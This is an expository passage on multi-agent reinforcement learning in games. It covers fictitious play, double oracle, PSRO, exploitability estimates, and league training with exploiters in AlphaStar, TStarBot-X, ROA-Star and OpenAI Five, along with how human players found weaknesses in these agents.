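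Convergence can be slow. If the learner above keeps its current move when moves tie for best, it plays increasingly long runs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds. After about 10,000 rounds, a best response still earns 0.008 per round, about 80 times as much as under the other tie-breaking rule. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) traces the slowness in such games to repeated strategies. Its learner works out the move fictitious play would make next, adds it to the record, and responds to the updated record.

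The guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy is always a single move, which an opponent can beat every time. To play the average strategy, an agent has to keep its old policies and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

### Building a population from best responses

Fictitious play gives every past strategy equal weight, including the weak early ones. The double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game. It starts with a short list of strategies for each player and finds the equilibrium of the game in which players can use only those strategies. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture. If a response does better than the player's current mixture, the method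 adds it to that player's list and solves the small game again. When neither player can do better, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, the method adds paper, the best reply to rock. With rock and paper available, both players always choose paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is an equal mixture. No reply improves on it, so the method stops after two additions. In the worst case, the method has to list nearly every strategy in a game, but it often needs far fewer.

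Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply this idea to games where nobody can compute a best response. Each entry on the list is a trained policy, usually a neural network. The algorithm plays the policies against one another to estimate a table of payoffs and uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents. It then trains a new policy against that mixture by reinforcement learning and adds it to the list. A mixture with all its weight on the newest policy gives ordinary self-play, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give a version of the double oracle. The paper also introduced joint-policy correlation, a measure of how much policies depend on the partners they trained with.

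PSRO loses the double oracle's guarantee because a trained policy may not be a best response. If training finds no improvement, the population may be at an equilibrium, or the learning algorithm may have failed. The computation also grows with the population, since every new policy requires a full training run and matches against all the others.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that PSRO can also stop too early. In the disc game, any three policies that form a cycle around the centre already contain the equilibrium as a mixture. Nothing beats that mixture, so PSRO stops adding policies, even if the three are close to the centre and too weak to exploit a bad opponent. The proposed remedy is to train each useful policy only against those it beats or ties, with opponents weighted by their share of the equilibrium. Policies aren't trained against opponents that beat them because this reduces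 the population's variety. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors. The opposite can happen in a game with many narrow exploits, where the population can fill with specialists.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on Colonel Blotto, with three areas and ten coins, and on a smoother, related game. Training on strengths produced the best populations, equilibrium weights and equal weights performed about the same, and the final policy from ordinary self-play did worst. But when they kept every version that self-play had produced, that population slightly outperformed both equilibrium and equal weights in Blotto. In that game, keeping the old policies seems to have mattered at least as much as how the algorithm chose among them.

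### Why a failed attack proves little

A policy's exploitability is the most that any opponent could win against it, but in a large game no one can try every opponent. Researchers instead find one strong opponent and measure how much it wins. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so this result is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from chance variation in the matches. An attacker that wins 90 per cent of its games therefore proves that the victim is weak, but if it wins only half, a different attacker or different training might still expose a weakness.

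Local best response is an early shortcut from poker research. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, describes it as an attacker that is given the victim's strategy and uses it to work out which cards the victim is likely to hold. The attacker then chooses an action as if both players would only check or call for the rest of the hand. Because it looks only one action ahead, it needs little computation but can't plan a bluff over several rounds. *OpenHoldem* also trains an attacker by deep reinforcement learning. Because the victim never changes, this attacker faces a stationary environment, and any single-agent algorithm can train it.

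Timbers and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, extended this approach beyond poker. Before each action, their attacker searches possible continuations, using the victim's own policy to generate the victim's replies. A neural network directs the search and learns from its results. In the published version (2022), they call the method ISMCTS-BR, for information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response.

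Even an attacker that searches well needs some success to learn from. If it loses every game, it gets the same reward whatever it tries, so the reward doesn't distinguish promising strategies from hopeless ones. Strong victims are therefore the hardest to test, and a low measured exploitability may partly reflect how rarely the attacker won during training.

### A fighting game

Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), is one of the few studies to compare training methods directly by training opponents to exploit the resulting policies. The work first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on arcade fighting games. In the two-player experiments, both sides played Ryu in Street Fighter II. The agents saw only the screen and could perform each special move with a single action.

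The comparison covered five methods. In independent learning, each side trains against the other's current policy. The two-timescale variant makes one side learn much more slowly, which guarantees convergence under some mathematical assumptions. The other three were fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training, which adds exploiters to the population. These last three all started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

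Ding then froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. An unexploitable policy would hold any attacker to a win rate of about 50 per cent.

| Training method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Best Elo, left / right | Attacker's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
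| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced a much stronger player but did not make it much harder to exploit. By the Elo formula, the best league policy on the left should beat the best independently trained policy on the right about 95 per cent of the time. But the attackers beat the league's policies 94 per cent of the time on both sides, compared with 96 and 91 per cent against the independently trained policies.

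Ding concludes that training against other learners improves robustness, because almost every policy did better than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. The improvement is small. Results varied by up to five percentage points between repeated runs, and every attacker won at least 88 per cent of its games, which left little room for the methods to differ. The methods also used very different amounts of training.

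The test put fictitious self-play and PSRO at a particular disadvantage because the attacker faced only one policy from each. Their theoretical guarantees of low exploitability apply to the mixture, and a single member of a good mixture can be as exploitable as always playing rock. An attacker that faced a policy drawn at random from the mixture before each match might have done much worse. The experiment does show what happens when someone trains a population and then deploys only its highest-rated member.

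Human players could also beat these agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks, although the agents defended sensibly when a human attacked. Finding these weaknesses therefore did not require millions of steps of machine training.

### Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) tested Solly, an agent that had already played skilled humans, with a trained attacker. Solly plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which each player holds a private hand of digits. Players take turns either raising a bid on how many times a digit appears across all the hands or challenging the last bid. If everyone challenges, the bidder may bid once more. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid was correct and otherwise pays one unit to each. Most of the games used a reduced version with three digits per hand, each from 1 to 3.

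Solly learned by self-play with regularised Nash dynamics, an algorithm designed to avoid cycling. It reduces the reward when a policy moves too far from a reference policy, which dampens the cycling. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference. The method has strong guarantees of converging to an equilibrium with two players but none with three, where even an exact equilibrium would not protect a player from losing.

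Solly played against seven experienced players who had often played for thousands of dollars. In two-player games, it won 48 per cent of 100 hands in the reduced game and 55 per cent with five digits per hand. In the three-player game, against two humans, it won 54 per cent of hands and gained 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with no advantage on either side.

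To estimate exploitability in the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues held two copies of Solly fixed and trained an attacker to play the remaining seat. Each attacker was a small neural network with three layers of 64 units, trained for a million steps. They trained a separate attacker for each position at the table and repeated this against versions of Solly from different points in its training. Against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, the attackers earned about 1 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2 for winning every bid. Against later versions, they earned about 0.25, with little difference between positions.

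The decline is good evidence that self-play made Solly harder to exploit, because the same kind of attacker faced every version. The final figure is less certain, because a different learning algorithm might have exploited Solly more. Attackers with layers four times as large did no better, which makes it less likely that the attacker's network was too small. Dewey and colleagues call the score a lower bound. The score also can't be compared directly with the Street Fighter results, because the deal of the digits limits how often any attacker can win.

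In the two-player game, Solly won 55 per cent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 model, but only 44 per cent against an attacker trained to beat Solly. The attacker gained 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. The human experts gained 4 units over their 100 hands, with a standard error of 10. A human who exploited the same weakness just as well as the attacker could easily have finished the session without a clear profit.

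## How does league training counter narrow strategies?

In league training, self-play includes agents called exploiters, which are trained to find weaknesses in the agent that the designers want to improve. DeepMind developed the method for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster, the top human rank, in 2019. Exploiters made AlphaStar stronger and harder to beat with a single trick, but human players still found tactics that it handled badly.

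In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies in real time, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. Players see only the areas around their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. Most units are strong against some units and weak against others, which gives the game many rock-paper-scissors cycles.

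According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play, which trains against an equal mixture of past versions of the agent, did not produce strong agents. The post compares an exploiter to a friend who practises one strategy to expose a player's flaws, rather than trying to beat everyone.

### Starting from human games

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a neural network for each race to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. These networks alone ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

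Imitation was necessary because random exploration rarely finds a new strategy in StarCraft. A policy that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. Reinforcement learning will then discourage aircraft, even if they would be the better choice after thousands of well-chosen actions.

Human games continued to shape the agents after imitation ended. The learning algorithm penalised a policy when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the agents that DeepMind wanted to improve also earned a bonus for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game. The network received a summary of that strategy, called z, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the human made and recorded what else appeared in the game. Apart from this bonus, the reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for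 a loss.

### Three roles in the league

The league consists of agents that are still learning and frozen copies of their earlier versions. In AlphaStar's league, twelve agents learned at once. Each race had one main agent, which was the intended product, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All started from the imitation networks, but they followed different rules:

| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
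|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies if it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

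At AlphaStar's training speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. The main agent plays 15 per cent of its games against strong past exploiters and "forgotten" opponents, which are earlier main agents it can no longer beat. If the league contains neither, the main agent spends those games on self-play.

A main exploiter trains to find flaws in the current main agents. If it wins less than 20 per cent of its games against them, it plays half its games against their earlier copies, which it has a better chance of beating and learning from. A league exploiter trains to find a strategy that no player in the league can beat. Neither type needs a strong defence, because main exploiters train only against main agents and so never target other exploiters.

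Resetting an exploiter gives it a chance to find a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one. A frozen copy from before the reset stays in the league, so the main agents keep facing the old attack. Main agents never reset because they have to combine defences against everything the exploiters have found.

### Choosing the opponent

With hundreds of frozen players in the league, a main agent that picked opponents at random would waste many games on players it almost always beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the agent's win rates to choose more useful opponents. If x_B is the probability that agent A beats player B, then

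probability of playing B = f(x_B) / sum of f(x_C) over every candidate C,

where f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which is largest for an opponent that the agent beats half the time.

Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares of games:

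| Agent's win rate | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting pushes the agent to beat every player in the league, whereas equal weights push it towards a high average win rate. The difference matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose an agent beats 99 opponents 95 per cent of the time but wins only 10 per cent of games against one exploiter. Its average win rate is still 94 per cent. With equal weights, it would meet the exploiter in one game out of 100, compared with about 77 under the default weighting, (1 − x)².

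Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use the weighting x(1 − x), which favours opponents near their own level, because they would learn little from opponents that nearly always beat them.

PFSP can only choose among players already in the league. If no exploiter has found a weakness, no weighting will make the main agent correct it.

### What the exploiters and human games contributed

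Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in smaller experiments, which used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games and 10 billion training steps. They measured the main agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents. They also measured relative population performance, the expected result when two populations play each other and each uses its best mixture of members. A high score means a population can exploit the other without being very exploitable itself.

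| League members | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter helped, but better population performance does not necessarily mean that the main agent is stronger when it plays alone. The Elo result is more direct evidence that the main agent improved. However, the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league, and agents trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them.

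Another experiment, without exploiters, measured strength and forgetting separately. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 from an equal mix of self-play and PFSP. But against the past version it did worst against, the self-play agent won only 46 per cent of games on average over training, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. PFSP alone led to roughly as little forgetting as the mixture but reached an Elo of only 1273, and fictitious self-play reached 1143. The mixture learned quickly because of self-play and retained what it had learned because it also played past versions.

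Human data made the largest difference. An agent trained without it reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. An agent trained only to imitate human play reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network, without further human guidance, raised this only to 1020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play gave 1400, and adding rewards for following human strategies gave 1540.

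AlphaStar's league therefore improved and recombined strategies that people already used, rather than learning StarCraft from scratch. This human guidance may also have left weaknesses in the agents undetected, because exploiters restarted from human play and had little chance of finding an attack very different from anything in the recordings.

### Attacks and answers within the league

DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* post (January 2019) describes an earlier 14-day league in which strategies replaced one another. The league trained only Protoss agents and gave them individual goals, such as beating one particular competitor or using more of a certain unit, instead of the three roles used later.

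Early in training, agents in the league favoured quick attacks with photon cannons (armed towers) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). These attacks win quickly against an unprepared opponent but leave the attacker behind if they fail. As other agents learned to survive these attacks, agents moved towards slower strategies. Some agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their economies, and others sacrificed two aircraft called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

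Later in the league, exploiters tried different combinations of units much faster than the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among Protoss players, counting only those in which each player won at least 70 per cent of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters were specialists that other players could beat, while newer main agents consistently beat both exploiters and older main agents.

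The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against a separate set of 17 agents, each trained to use a particular human strategy. But the exploiters' results would also have declined if they had become worse at finding the weaknesses that remained. The tests against the 17 agents could not rule this out because those agents used strategies that the researchers had already thought of.

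### Anonymous matches against people

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, through anonymous accounts. The final version played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in Grandmaster with every race. A professional player had approved the limits on how often it could act and how much of the map it could view at once.

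These matches measured how well AlphaStar did against people who did not know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues state that they "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They stopped an earlier round of testing because, after 50 games, they could no longer be sure that opponents were unaware of its identity. They later spread the final version's games across several accounts to make it harder to identify. These precautions made sense for estimating an ordinary rating, but they prevented opponents from studying AlphaStar and trying to exploit the same weakness again.

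AlphaStar's clearest early defeat came against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest Protoss players. After losing all five of his games against the January version, he beat a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. The Escapist attributes his win to AlphaStar's habits of building an army of mostly one unit type and moving it as a single group.

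In the first series, AlphaStar drew a different agent from the league's equilibrium mixture for each game, so MaNa could not learn one policy's habits and exploit them in the next game. The version on Battle.net used a single network for each race. After its release, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### How human players won

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) examined the 90 published replays of the final Battle.net version. One loss began with a Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds near the opponent's base and advances with photon cannons. AlphaStar had learned to stop this by sending workers to destroy the unfinished buildings. But its opponent put a cannon and two supporting structures in a narrow space, which split up the workers. They failed to destroy the cannon in time, and AlphaStar lost.

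Quick cannon attacks had been common in the January league, and one of the 17 test strategies was a cannon rush. AlphaStar had therefore encountered the strategy and learned a defence, but the defence failed when the opponent changed the layout.

In another game, AlphaStar was close to winning when its opponent began killing its workers with Battlecruisers, large warships that can jump across the map. AlphaStar never found an effective response and eventually flew its unarmed Overlords into the warships. Another opponent beat AlphaStar's Zerg agent by building armed structures near the agent's base early in the game. Liu notes that this agent rarely sent workers to scout, which made early attacks more dangerous.

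AlphaStar also lost a game in which it had a population of 135 to its opponent's 38. Each side attacked the other's base, but the human destroyed buildings faster and hid some of his own. AlphaStar's much larger army wandered around the map without finding the hidden buildings. In another game, invisible Lurkers drove back its attacks for several minutes. AlphaStar could have built a unit that detects Lurkers but did not.

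The replays support the conclusion that AlphaStar's policy responded badly to some situations, including ones that human players would find simple. This is narrower than Liu's claim that AlphaStar lacks reasoning and planning. The replays also cannot show how reliable these attacks were, because each was a single win against an anonymous account. Some of the attacks used ordinary strategies that might also beat a person. To establish an opponent exploit, the same player would have to repeat the attack against AlphaStar and also try it against other opponents.

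Liu also found that AlphaStar used few strategies. Its Protoss agent began every match by harassing the opponent with the same two types of unit, and its Zerg agent used much the same plan in 93.3 per cent of games. This is predictable, because each main agent is trained to find a best response, and that training does not reward varied play. The league may contain many strategies even when its best player mostly uses one.

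### TStarBot-X: when exploiters cannot keep up

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league at Tencent. They trained agents only on Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map, and their league processed data at about one-thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a rush with small, fast Zerglings or a push with Roaches. Agents across the league used few types of unit.

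The resets caused much of the problem. On the smaller system, training an exploiter for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, an exploiter that restarted from human play could not catch up with the main agent, which had kept learning. Tencent's imitation network was also weaker than DeepMind's, which left the exploiter further behind.

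Han and colleagues started some exploiters from six additional imitation networks, each trained on human games that featured particular units or tactics, such as invisible Lurkers or an early attack with workers. They also introduced an exploiter that could continue from one of its own earlier versions instead of resetting to human play. It chose a version that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, preferring the one closest to 50. Such a version was still behind but had a realistic chance of finding a winning attack.

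Hand-written rules also encouraged the main agent to respond in certain ways, such as building a detector after seeing Lurkers. Late in training, a penalty kept the agent close to its own previous version, which allowed it to move further from the weak imitation network. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league and produced stronger main agents.

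The finished agent adapted its play to different attacks. It built more detectors against Lurkers, built many anti-air Hydralisks against flying Mutalisks, and answered a Zergling and Baneling rush with the same units. It won 35 of 36 games against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster. But both Masters usually played other races, and the agent could see without moving a camera. The Grandmaster who won the other game said the agent was poor at handling several tasks at once.

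### ROA-Star: giving exploiters a direction

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, another Tencent project, Huang, Wu and colleagues ran a reconstruction of AlphaStar's league for ten days and found that the exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that a strong main agent is too difficult to exploit by searching the whole strategy space freely. Their system, ROA-Star, instead assigns most exploiters a strategy to investigate.

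The strategies came from human games, which the researchers grouped by build order, the sequence in which a player makes units and buildings. They selected 193 examples and tracked how often the main agent won with each and how accurately it could carry each one out. They used these results to create two kinds of exploiter:

- **Exploitative exploiters** start from a copy of the current main agent and refine a strategy with which it already wins often. They look mainly for mistakes in the control of individual units.
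- **Explorative exploiters** start from human play and learn a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. They look for attacks that the league has not explored.

Each exploiter has time to become good at its assignment because it keeps the same one until its next reset. About half the resets produce an explorative exploiter, 30 per cent an exploitative one and 20 per cent an ordinary one with no assignment.

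Rewarding an exploiter for resembling its assigned strategy did not work, because the exploiter could collect most of the reward by building common units while leaving out a crucial one. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded explorative exploiters for each correct item in the build order only until the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed them towards the item they had missed. In tests on six rarely used build orders, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed any of the sequences correctly, while those trained with the new method produced the last item correctly between 50 and 80 per cent of the time.

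After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents from ROA-Star and the reconstructed AlphaStar against every player from both leagues. AlphaStar won 70.2 per cent of its games on average but only 1 per cent against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1 per cent on average and 44 per cent against its toughest opponent, so the averages understated the difference in robustness. ROA-Star's advantage came only partly from goal-directed exploiters, since it also learned to predict its opponent's strategy and earned rewards for scouting.

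The comparison also gave ROA-Star one advantage, because its main agent had trained against the exploiters in its league and AlphaStar had not. A new attacker might still find a more serious weakness than any existing player had found. The league-trained agents in *FightLadder* lost most of their games to new attackers.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether professional players could learn to exploit ROA-Star over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches did not test. Three Protoss professionals each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star did well at first, but its win rate fell as the players tried more strategies. It won 12 of its 20 games against one player and 10 of 20 against each of the others.

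No player found an attack that won every time, which is better evidence of robustness than a rating from anonymous games. But the falling win rate suggests that the professionals were still learning how to beat ROA-Star when the test ended. The games also used only one map and one race, so they don't show how it would handle unfamiliar conditions.

### Using the opponent's own estimate

*Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte et al., 2024) describes a method for training exploiters faster. An ordinary exploiter often doesn't learn whether its actions worked until the game ends. In a league, however, it trains against a frozen agent whose neural network is available, and that network may estimate how well the agent is doing. The Minimax Exploiter earns more reward for reaching positions that this network rates as bad for the opponent.

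For each action, its reward is

r − αγ × max over a of Q(s′, a),

where r is the ordinary reward from the game, s′ is the next situation, and Q(s′, a) is the opponent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a. The discount factor is γ, and α controls how much the estimate matters. When the game ends, only r remains. In practice, the researchers also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive, since the exploiter could otherwise collect rewards by prolonging the game.

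The opponent's estimate is useful only as a hint. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues tested exploiters against an opponent that looked just three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on this estimate failed to learn, but one that gave the estimate a weight of 0.01 learned faster than an ordinary exploiter. In a boxing game, a simple reward for landing punches worked better than the Minimax reward.

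The largest test used duels between knights in For Honor, a commercial fighting game. Over 100 hours, the Minimax Exploiter reached an 85 per cent win rate against successive main agents 16 times, while an ordinary exploiter did so 13 times. The best main agent from 24-hour runs with the Minimax Exploiter won 66 to 80 per cent of its duels against the best agents from leagues with three other types of exploiter.

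This method may be least helpful for finding serious blind spots. If a flawed agent's network predicts a win just before an attack succeeds, that estimate will steer the exploiter away from the attack. A small α limits the problem because the final win still counts for much more than the estimate. The method also requires access to the opponent's network, which a designer has within a league but would not normally have for a rival's system.

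### The cost of a league

Every exploiter needs its own training run, so searching for weaknesses can take more computation than training the main agent. The figures below cover each project's full league, except that the For Honor project did not state its total number of CPU cores:

| System | Learning agents | AI processors | CPU cores | Games at once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
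| AlphaStar | 12 | 3,072 TPU cores | 50,400 | 192,000 | 44 days |
| TStarBot-X | 9 | 144 GPUs | 13,440 | 6,720 | 57 days |
| ROA-Star | 4 | 256 GPUs | 18,400 | 9,600 | 50 days |
| Minimax Exploiter in For Honor | 2 | 2 GPUs | – | 40, at double speed | 1 to 4 days |

TPU cores and GPUs are different kinds of processor, so counts of them can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues describe ROA-Star as using orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but its main agent trained for about 44 billion steps, roughly a quarter of the 190 billion or so for each of AlphaStar's main agents. The reduction across the whole league was larger because ROA-Star had a third as many learning agents, but it also learned only one race.

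Some recent projects vary the learner's opponents without continually training new exploiters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75 per cent of opponents from the learner's past versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies. Four of these learned to drive fast laps without considering opponents, and the other 16 learned by racing one another. The fixed policies expose the learner to styles that self-play might miss, but they cannot adapt to find the learner's latest weakness.

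*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong policies, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players. The agent learns to play soundly by facing the strong opponents. By facing the flawed ones, it learns to recognise and punish mistakes, which an equilibrium strategy may fail to do.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests more directly whether learned exploiters help, using a game where agents share a resource and can challenge one that takes too much. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had exploitability scores between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for agents trained against a fixed opponent that always claimed the resource. An unprotected group scores 6. Because the fixed opponent made the same claim every time, agents trained against it did not learn when a challenge was worthwhile.

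## What did OpenAI Five show about self-play without dedicated exploiters?

OpenAI Five showed that self-play without a league of exploiters can produce a policy that beats world champions. OpenAI built it for Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and in April 2019 let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of those games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot had beaten top professionals in 2017 and then lost to unusual tactics almost immediately.

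### The one-on-one bot of 2017

Each Dota 2 player controls a hero, a character that grows stronger by gaining experience and buying items with gold. Both teams regularly receive creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march along three lanes towards the enemy base. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base.

The 2017 bot learned one-on-one Dota 2 by self-play, with rewards for winning and for basics such as health. It could choose only from a few dozen item sets approved by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had beaten the former world champion Dendi on stage and gone undefeated that week against many top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, added that the professional Pajkatt had won one game out of three by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He baited the bot into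 a fight and then healed himself. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand.

OpenAI responded by adding Pajkatt's items to the approved list so the bot would encounter them in self-play. Two days later, the newest version began losing a lot of health at the start of each game. It was baiting its training opponents into attacking, though the behavior looked like a fault. Further self-play taught the bot to counter the trick. In the meantime, OpenAI used an older version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

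Some of the bot's unfamiliar play was sound. The professional Sumail noticed that it used its ranged attack, called a raze, from outside its opponent's view. The developers hadn't known that this stops the opponent's wand from gaining a charge. The tactic counts as a novel strategy because it relies on a rule of the real game and works against anyone with a wand. A semi-professional tester also surprised Arteezy, one of the world's best players, with a strategy learned from the bot.

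OpenAI then invited players at the tournament to beat the bot by any means possible. In over 1,000 games, they found three kinds of attack that worked:

- **Creep pulling:** A player repeatedly lured newly arrived creeps into a chase until dozens were following the player around the map. The bot's defensive tower eventually fell.
- **Early speed:** Two items made a player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use this lead to kill the bot once more.
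- **Early razes:** Several very strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

Creep pulling is the clearest opponent exploit because it depended on the bot failing to respond to a strange situation. Landing several razes quickly takes a lot of skill and might beat a person too. OpenAI expected to be able to fix all three the same way it fixed the wand problem, but that method requires someone to find each weakness first. For the team game, OpenAI wanted a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

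### Training the team of five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the later system. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. According to OpenAI (2019), the network accumulated about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

The network played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions. The past versions were there to prevent forgetting, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). If the current agent beat that version, the score changed to

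qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. When all versions are equally likely, a defeat lowers the score by 0.01 and reduces the version's weight by about 1 per cent. Versions that the agent beat easily therefore became rare. But a score never rose, so if the agent forgot how to beat an old version, that version would return to regular use only slowly, as the other scores fell.

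The opponent pool contained only past versions of OpenAI Five, so variety had to come from the game itself. Training randomised the heroes on each team and their starting gold, experience, speed and other attributes. It also added and removed items from each hero's usual set. The added items were chosen from those people buy, which was the system's only use of human game data. These item changes extended the remedy for Pajkatt's wand to items nobody had yet used to beat the bot.

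OpenAI also restricted the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve.

OpenAI Five's rewards were more detailed than those in hide-and-seek or AlphaStar's league. Winning earned each hero 5 points, destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and a hero that died lost 1. Heroes also earned small rewards for gold, experience and health. The system then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which made the game zero-sum. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent every ten minutes of play, because powerful heroes late in the game would otherwise have earned most of the total.

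These extra rewards sped up learning, but they didn't measure winning exactly. While debugging, a member of the team set 128 of the network's roughly 159 million parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced this improvement because the detailed reward stayed about the same.

### An unfamiliar style

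OpenAI Five played differently from human teams without relying on a flaw in the game. It moved its heroes around the map much more often than human teams, which usually assign heroes to different areas and move them only occasionally. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and readily used powerful abilities that people tend to save. Berner and colleagues base this description on players' comments and caution that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and probably reflects the detailed rewards.

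Early versions of OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. They won quickly if these fights went well, but fell behind if the other team avoided fighting. Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were losing, although they still relied heavily on group fights.

OpenAI Five also rated the hero Earthshaker much lower than people do, because it had trouble with the geometry of an ability called Fissure. This points to a general limit of self-play. If an agent plays a hero badly, its copies do too, so the agent gets little practice against an opponent who plays that hero well.

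### The champions and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. On 13 April 2019, after much more training, it beat OG, the team that had won that tournament, 2–0. Irpan (2019) noted that OG was no longer the consensus best team and stood about 11th in one ranking, but doubted that this mattered much.

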